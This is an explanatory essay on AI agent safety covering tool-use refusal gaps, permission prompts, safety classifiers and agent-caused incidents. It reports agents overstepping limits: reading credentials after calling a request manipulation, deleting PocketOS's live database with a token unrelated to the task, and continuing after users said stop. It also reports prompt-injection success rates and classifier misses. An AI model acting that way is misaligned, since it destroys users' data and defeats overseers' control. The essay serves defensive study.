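They then set the score back to its level in chat and ran the requests again. If the weakened signal were the whole cause, this should have stopped the forbidden calls. It stopped only 13% to 34% of them in four models, mostly because the models no longer called any tool. In the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, it stopped 90%, nearly all for the same reason. Between 80% and 96% of the calls that the five models still made were forbidden. Turning the signal up further could remove almost all the forbidden calls, but it also stopped much of the legitimate tool use or made the output unusable.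 The refusal direction seems to affect whether a model calls tools at all much more than whether the calls it makes are safe.

Rodríguez and colleagues measured a similar score and found that it still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. In chat, models refused even requests with low scores, but with tools the score had to be considerably higher before they refused. The difference in refusals was therefore largest for requests that scored as mildly harmful.

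They also found that adding tools shifts a model's internal numbers in many directions at once, and no more along the harm direction than along a random one. The drop in the score may therefore be a side effect of this general shift rather than the cause of the forbidden calls, which would explain why restoring the score did so little in the other experiment. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two groups mostly tested different models. Nobody has yet shown which stage of training produces the higher threshold.

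Cartagena and Teixeira describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before acting. In that reasoning, it identified the request as an attempt at manipulation and stated that it should not help bypass security. It then concluded that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and tried to read four sets of production credentials. Software blocked the calls, but a business without such controls would not have had the safeguard the model relied on.

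### Training on whole runs

Developers can also train refusal on complete agent runs, including tool calls. The results so far are good enough to suggest that a model can have tools without this gap.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests that carry a risk. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but does not give the new dose. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did poorly, with safety scores between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 3 from one of two automated graders. They tended to act at the first opportunity. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After training on pairs of complete runs, with the safer run in each pair marked as preferred, it asked what the dose should be.

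When Plaut trained four models for safety and then for helpfulness, 84% of the safety gain survived on average. A score of 0% would mean the models ended up no safer than ones trained only for helpfulness, and 100% would mean they stayed as safe as ones trained only for safety. Plaut had expected a larger loss, because earlier research on chat had found that further training easily wears away a model's refusals.

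This is evidence against the worry that making agents more useful will undo their safety training. However, it comes from four fairly small models and one benchmark, and Plaut has not ruled out weak helpfulness training as the explanation. The safer models were also less helpful. No order of training produced a model that did well on both safety and helpfulness, although OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so without this training.

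Plaut's safest behaviours often involve asking the user. If the agent receives the request for a new dose at 2 a.m., its question goes unanswered until somebody reads it. This delays the change in the patient's dose, but somebody can still find the unanswered question.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a refusal tool, which ends the run and records a reason, and the option of writing out a safety check before each action. As plain tool-using agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks. With the refusal tool and its accompanying instructions, they refused 92% and 91% without any further training. They also began refusing harmless tasks, 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5. Even when GPT-5 never refused, its average harm score was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its initial refusal rate of zero overstates how harmful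 it was.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained four open-weight models. For each task, the model produced several runs, and another model compared them in pairs and picked the safer and more appropriate run. The comparison covered every step, so an unsafe action could count against a run even if its final message was harmless. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 74% to 87% and the harm score halved. But six repeats of the same training gave refusal rates from 75% to 94%, so the true gain could be small. Phi-4 initially refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training cut that to 19%, but it also cut refusals of harmful tasks from 94% to 88%.

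A few refusals in the training data can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. They used 2,740 recorded runs: 2,199 of ordinary tasks, 460 in which an agent avoided a hazard and finished the job, and 81 in which it refused. On a test of harmful outcomes, training raised the share of runs in which the agent avoided the harm from 5% to 66.3%, but only to 13% without the 81 refusals. When the researchers replaced the hazard examples with more refusals, the agent avoided about as much harm but completed 43% of ordinary tasks instead of 50%. Later training aimed purely at completing tasks lowered avoidance only slightly, to 64.3%, which fits Plaut's result.

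The avoidance figure is generous, because an agent that gets lost on the way to a harmful outcome counts as having avoided it.

In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) trained an agent on examples made from its own failed runs. Before training, the agent complied with 64% to 78% of harmful AgentHarm requests, depending on the category. Afterwards it complied with 9% to 16%.

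### How far the tests can be trusted

The experiments all found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied widely. All of them simulated some or all of the tools. Gupta and colleagues never executed the tool calls, so each run ended before the model could see a result and change course. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could, though many current agents use it. The leading models in Cartagena and Teixeira's test did use it, but that test defines harm strictly. In four of its six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, even if the model only read the data and then declined.

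Some of the requests are harmful only in context. Transferring $2,000, for example, is a violation only because of the bank's rule. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise bad requests, so it helps little when the request is ordinary and the harm comes from how the agent fulfils it. Part of what Yu and colleagues measured is therefore more a failure to follow a rule in the instructions than a failure to refuse.

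The harness also affects the result. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,520 trials with five leading models acting as personal assistants in realistic workspaces. The harmful instructions came from planted files, emails and web pages rather than from the user, so the trials are weak evidence of whether a model would refuse a user's request. Attacks succeeded in 40% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 40%, in a harness called OpenClaw, but its rate was 48.6% in another harness, Nanobot. A business that changes its harness can't assume the old safety figures still apply.

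At least some limits can hold when a model acts. In the OpenClaw trials, Sonnet 4.6 also never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% or more of the cases designed to provoke such behavior.

### A score that stays high

Llama-3.1-8B refuses 94% of harmful requests when tested in chat. After a customer connects it to a payment system, it may refuse only one harmful task in ten. The chat score stays the same because the chat test doesn't include a payment system, and no error message appears. In an unattended run, the model may even make a harmful tool call and then politely refuse in its final message, so the user may never learn about the call.

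Some developers now test the two kinds of refusal separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful chat requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much more reliable than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious requests in Claude Code, though it also refused more legitimate ones. In both cases, Anthropic needed the agent test to learn how the model would act as an agent.

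A business can run a small version of this test on its own agent. It can connect the agent to a dummy payment tool that moves no money, send it requests that it should refuse, and count the calls to the tool, whatever the agent writes. In live use, the business can search transcripts for runs that end in a refusal but contain a forbidden call. It should count blocked calls as well as completed ones. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced the amount of personal data that reached the user, but they detected no fall in how often the models attempted them. A log of only completed actions would miss these attempts, which could succeed if somebody later connects a tool that the block doesn't cover.

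## Permission prompts and the person who approves them

If a model fails to refuse a harmful action, a person may still stop it by rejecting a permission prompt. The harness's rules determine which tool calls need a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode can read files in the project folder freely, but needs approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. The harness pauses the agent and shows the user the proposed action. The user can approve it once, approve it and ask not to see similar prompts again, or reject it.

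A permission prompt protects the user only if they read the command, understand what it will do and are willing to say no. In an unattended run, nobody is there to do this, so the agent waits. A hotel owner who leaves an agent to repair the booking form at 6 p.m. may find in the morning that it stopped at 6:04 to ask whether it could run a test. The delay is annoying enough that the owner will want to avoid another.

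### How allow-rules remove the prompt

Suppose the test was a Python script, and the owner creates an allow-rule by choosing not to see prompts again for commands beginning with "python". A Python program can do almost anything on the computer that the owner can, including deleting last year's bookings, so the rule is broader than it looks. The settings still show Manual mode, and the harness still prompts for some commands, but it no longer prompts for "python" commands, which could do great damage.

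Many users have rules like this. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow whole programming languages, which has much the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Anthropic also found that 62% had at some point used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Someone with a broad allow-rule, unlike someone using bypass mode, may believe the prompts are still protecting them.

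*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

Missing and unhelpful prompts also contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview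 of the changes would.

### What the approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic said that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, slightly below the 97% it reported in August. The company attributes the high rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of user fatigue, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of requests. Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second agent reviews requests in place of the user, approved 99.1% of the requests it checked in OpenAI's internal traffic. But in a separate test, Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

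*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve prompts out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them one they should reject.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this in a controlled study published in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

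The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester rejected. The other two figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added little to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught about 5%.

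Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. Long tasks produce the most prompts, so a person supervising one is likely to be least attentive towards the end.

A real session may contain several dangerous commands, and approving one can be enough to cause harm. Suppose there are three, and the user independently has a 13.6% chance of catching each. The chance of catching all three is 0.136³, or about 0.25%. At least one dangerous command runs in 99.7% of such sessions, and all three run in about 64%. With the classifier's catch rate of 89%, at least one runs in about 30% of sessions (1 − 0.89³).

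Independence is doubtful, however. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how one person's decisions are related. If 13.6% of people read every prompt and the rest read none, the careful ones would catch all three commands, and at least one would run in 86.4% of sessions. Catching the first command may make someone read the next two more carefully, whereas fatigue has the opposite effect. The classifier's errors probably cluster too, because it is likely to treat similar commands alike. If it caught either all three or none, at least one would run in only 11% of sessions. Whichever assumption is right, the typical user in this study does far worse than the classifier.

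### How far the result carries

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that, at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it deliver about 25% more code changes. The 89% also depends on which commands the researchers chose. If those commands resembled the examples that engineers had used to design the classifier, the figure would overstate the classifier's performance.

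The testers had much less reason to stop a destructive command than a developer who could lose a month of work. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do lasting harm. This makes 13.6% a poor estimate for careful professionals working on their own systems. The low stakes explain the decline over the session less well, since the code belonged to someone else from the start. But testers who approved without reading may also have got through more prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

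A reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, so it also has to let harmless ones through. In a separate test in March, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

People did much better on a different task in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They read plain-language descriptions rather than shell commands, and the whole study took about 11 minutes, so they had little time to tire. Some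 may also have welcomed travel insurance that the task did not call for, in which case approving it was not clearly a mistake.

A second group in Yan's study saw prompts only for actions that an automated reviewer had sent to them. The reviewer sent all seven of the excessive actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. Sending a doubtful action to a person therefore prevents it only if that person rejects it.

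The third group wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and later approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything by hand, but blocked fewer of the excessive actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulates users who tire as prompts accumulate, concludes that reducing prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

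### A classifier in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode starts with the user's permission rules but ignores broad ones such as the hotel owner's rule for Python. Reading files and editing ordinary project files don't need the classifier's approval. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first stage flagged, which removes most false alarms.

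The classifier assesses both the likely damage and whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user had not named that job and it might have belonged to someone else. By default, it also blocks deploying changes to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data to outsiders.

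To decide, the classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, and withholding the results protects against prompt injection. However, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a real search or made it up.

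Codex's auto-review checks an action only if it would cross the boundary of the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. A separate reviewing agent then weighs the user's intent, the likely impact and the security policy. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer also receives tool results and can make read-only checks. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

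Both products limit how often an agent can keep trying after a denial. OpenAI's harness interrupts the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, but a scripted run can't show a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended scripted runs at that point. According to the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action, so a finished job no longer indicates that the classifier found little to block.

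### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by having a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. The model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

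These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs overall. Users also chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic saw some of the successful attacks and strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had seen, so a separate set that Anthropic never had access to is better evidence. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

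Ordinary mistakes may be harder to catch than deliberate attacks. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

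*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness independently. It ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 tasks that deliberately left the limits of the request unclear. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The automatic reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

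These rates can't be compared with the 11% that auto mode missed in the tester study, because the commands in that study were clearly dangerous. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the violated rule appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so no classifier could have applied it. The person who made the request might have known the rule, which is an advantage of asking the user, provided the user reads the permission prompt.

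The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from those of the first test because the classifiers don't always decide the same way. Claude Code's classifier, given the same 24 actions three times, approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Yang and colleagues also had the agents repeat the whole tasks with the limits stated, and the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while a real user will forget some.

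Some errors remained because some commands identify their target only by a number. When several models were given the same test as reviewers, they missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations if they were told the limits but not shown tool results, and 4% if they were also shown the results. Auto mode withholds tool results to protect against planted text, which makes this kind of mistake harder to catch.

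When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode is now the default, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic found that people who were answering prompts all session caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A user in auto mode can instead set a rule that always requires a prompt before particular actions, such as publishing a website, and may take more care over two prompts a week than over two hundred a day.

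### Reviewing the plan instead

A user can also review an agent's plan before the agent starts work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent examines the files and proposes a plan, but normally can't edit the project until the user approves it. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plan review suits unattended runs much better than prompts during the run, because the user decides before leaving.

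The 39% shows that users engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so many rejections may be about design or taste. Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands, not dangerous plans, so their results can't show whether users catch dangerous plans either.

People can also engage closely with an agent's proposals and still defer to it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but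 only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake, and the analysts might well have rejected a dangerous proposal. But their accounts suggest that people can adopt an agent's assumptions without noticing how much it influenced them. A user may edit a plan for ten minutes and never question an assumption the whole plan depends on.

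Plan review also doesn't cover the individual steps. One of the approval options in Anthropic's plan mode starts the work in auto mode, where the classifier checks actions in place of the user. Approving a plan to "remove old bookings from the test data" doesn't ensure that the agent will identify the test data correctly.

Plan review is most useful when the user turns the plan into specific limits, because the classifiers in Yang and colleagues' experiment did much better when they had such limits. The hotel owner could approve changing the date-checking code and testing it on a copy of the bookings, and add a rule blocking commands that change the live database. That rule applies in every mode, even if the classifier would have allowed the command. A second rule could require the owner's approval before the agent publishes the site. Then, if the agent finishes at midnight, the repaired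 form stays offline until the owner has tested it with a date in late February.

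## Standing instructions and the power to stop

The hotel owner could have typed "never change the live database" at the start of the job instead of adding a rule to the harness. That sentence would be a prompt rule, which is part of the text the model receives before each tool call and makes a forbidden call less likely. The harness rule is an enforced limit, because the harness blocks a forbidden call whatever the model has written. Other software can enforce limits too, such as a database that issues a password for reading but not deleting.

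An enforced limit may have gaps, but it still applies when the model overlooks it. A prompt rule protects only as long as the model follows it. That is often enough in chat. If a cook tells a chatbot to leave out peanuts and the tenth recipe contains them, the cook sees the mistake before going shopping and repeats the instruction. In an unattended run, people may not notice that the model has forgotten a rule until it has caused damage.

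Long runs also give a model more chances to break a rule. Suppose it follows a rule 99.9% of the times the rule applies. If lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1% over ten occasions and about 39% over 500 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

The 99.9% figure is invented, and measured results vary widely. Llama 3.1 70B broke the simulated bank's transfer limit, or tried to, in most runs. The newer agents tested by Yang and colleagues stayed in scope in all 384 runs where the request stated the limits. A true rate of exceeding the limits of up to about 0.8% per run could still produce that result, and the runs were single tasks rather than weeks of continuous work.

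### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before release. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting firm, stored the company's data.

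*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a key, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's software carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups stored with it appeared to be deleted too.

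The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system still billed them.

Crane wrote this about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable. Railway could recover it because it keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as a data-centre failure. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data fits the first days but not the final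 outcome.

### What the "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and another that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests. It then listed the principles it had violated, and news reports called the reply a confession.

The reply is text that a model generated in answer to an accusing question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems produce text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An apology is the most likely continuation of that conversation, whatever caused the deletion. The reply, as Crane published it, attributed the deletion to a guess that it would affect only the staging environment, which may describe what went wrong but isn't evidence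 of a motive.

Other parts of the reply are easier to check. The transcript would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. Crane also compared the quoted rules with Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, and found them consistent. A harness normally sends such rules with every call, so the model probably still had them and acted against them when it deleted the volume, much as an agent from the coding company Replit had ignored a code freeze in 2025.

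Read literally, though, the second rule didn't cover the deletion. The rule was about commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the model deleted the database through a request to a hosting company. Any sensible engineer would extend the rule from overwriting code to destroying a database. Whoever wrote it relied on the model to make that connection before acting, but the model made it in its reply, after the deletion.

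### Dividing the fault

The agent made the worst decision of the day when it deleted a volume without being asked to, using a key from outside its task and without checking what the volume contained. But an agent can't pay compensation or redesign a product, so the practical dispute is between the three companies.

Crane accuses Cursor of marketing safety it does not deliver. Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems, and its published advice recommends human approval for privileged operations. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to judge how far the tool failed and how far its settings allowed the deletion. Neither Live Science nor *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) quotes a response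 from Cursor. Live Science asked Anthropic for comment but had not received a reply when it published.

The harshest criticism is for Railway. According to Crane, its tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, its API deleted live data on a single request, and it stored backups in the same volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab disputes the claim about tokens. Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, since one for managing the live site's domains would probably have needed access to the live project.

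Railway's spokeswoman told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had called an old part of the API. She said much of the delay in answering PocketOS happened because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the case.

PocketOS left a powerful token in a file its agent could read and had no recent backup of its own outside Railway. Crane replies that the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* emphasises that the agent could work with production-level access. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply put the blame on leaving the token in "a random file".

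All three could have prevented the loss, but Railway was best placed to do so because it had already built the right safeguard. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. API requests skipped the wait because, Abdelwahab explains, automated deployment scripts relied on the API acting immediately. Railway built the safeguard on the assumption that anyone deleting data by mistake would be a person using the website. It still worked there, but agents used the API, so it was already failing for them, unnoticed, before April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

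Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course provider DataTalks.Club, reached a similar conclusion about his own setup after losing a live database in March, when Claude Code tried to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. His host, AWS, restored the data within 24 hours. According to Chandler, Grigorev admitted that he had over-relied on the agent. He then added safeguards that didn't change the agent or its instructions: backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and deletion protection in AWS and in Terraform, the program that manages his servers.

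### How a rule can disappear

The PocketOS agent probably still had its rules, but context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary, can remove a rule. A model usually writes the summary, and it may leave out an instruction such as "ask me first", which is only a few words among thousands and can look like a remark about a finished step. If it does, the agent continues from a text with no sign that anyone gave the instruction.

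In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. She told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction. It deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reported.

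Yue's posts show that she gave the instruction and that the agent went on to delete email. But CoClaw, an unofficial site about the software, notes that the public record doesn't independently confirm her explanation that compaction removed the instruction. Her explanation is plausible because compaction easily loses instructions given only in the chat, and VelvetShark points out that she never saved hers to a file.

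*Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) explains that system prompts, recent messages and files loaded at the start of a session tend to survive compaction, while instructions given early in a long conversation are the most likely to be lost. It describes how the software works but does not report how often instructions disappear.

Yue's weeks of good results on the test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem if that inbox was too small to fill the model's working text. In that case the harness never had to summarise anything, so it couldn't have dropped the rule. A better test would have used disposable copies of emails, in an inbox large enough to force the harness to summarise.

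In OpenClaw, the agent can save important information before compaction to files that the harness loads again later, according to codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*. This should help, although the model still has to recognise which information is important. A user can avoid that problem by writing the rule into a permanent file, but the rule is still only text that the model might not follow, as PocketOS found.

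An enforced limit would have been simple for the job Yue described. To suggest which emails to delete, the agent needed only permission to read them. If it had not also had permission to delete them, its delete commands would have failed after it lost the instruction, and the inbox would have stayed intact.

### What happens when someone says stop

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened. The screenshot Willison describes shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on.

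A stop message in a chat window is also a prompt rule. It waits in a queue until the harness adds it to the model's text, which may happen only between tool calls or when the current turn ends. Even then, it works only if the model complies. The screenshot can't show whether Yue's messages were still queued or the model received them and carried on. Crane recounts a clearer case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Limits enforced by software can also fail. A member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in how the software enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes.

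Shutting down the harness is more reliable because it doesn't need the model's cooperation. How much it stops depends on where the work is at that moment.

| Work under way | Typing "stop" | Shutting down the harness |
|---|---|---|
| The model is choosing its next tool call | Works if the message arrives in time and the model obeys | Works |
| A command is running on the same computer | Usually has no effect until the command ends | Works if the shutdown also ends the command |
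| Another company's server has accepted a request | No effect on that request | No effect on that request |
| The agent has scheduled a job or started another agent | Works if the agent goes on to cancel the job | The job may continue elsewhere |

One command in Yue's screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A loop like this can delete hundreds of emails within one tool call, during which the model cannot receive a message. At PocketOS, nobody could have stopped the deletion once Railway had accepted the request. A good stop function therefore has to end the programs the agent started, cancel the actions it has queued and revoke its credentials, so anything still running elsewhere loses its access.

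All of this depends on someone being there to notice. Yue was watching her phone and still lost more than 200 emails. If the same run had started at 3 a.m. while she was asleep, it would have emptied her inbox by morning, even with a working stop button. When nobody is watching, software can do part of the job, for example by pausing a run after twenty deletions or a set amount of spending. But someone has to choose those thresholds beforehand, and an agent that does its damage in a single request never reaches them.

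### Microsoft's two approaches

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters (2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

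*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the parts of the code that matter for long runs. Models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. They must stay within the bounds set by operators and not expand their goals. If a model delegates work to another agent, that agent must have limits at least as strict and must also obey shutdown instructions. This last rule addresses the bottom row of the table, where stopping one agent leaves another running.

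Microsoft had not yet used the code to train anything when it published the draft. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company planned a six-week consultation, then a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models from 2027. Training on such principles could make models follow them more reliably than a line in a prompt does, and they wouldn't be lost during compaction. But they would still only describe how a model should behave. A model trained never to exceed its task can misjudge what the task includes, and one that never resists shutdown still runs until somebody shuts it down.

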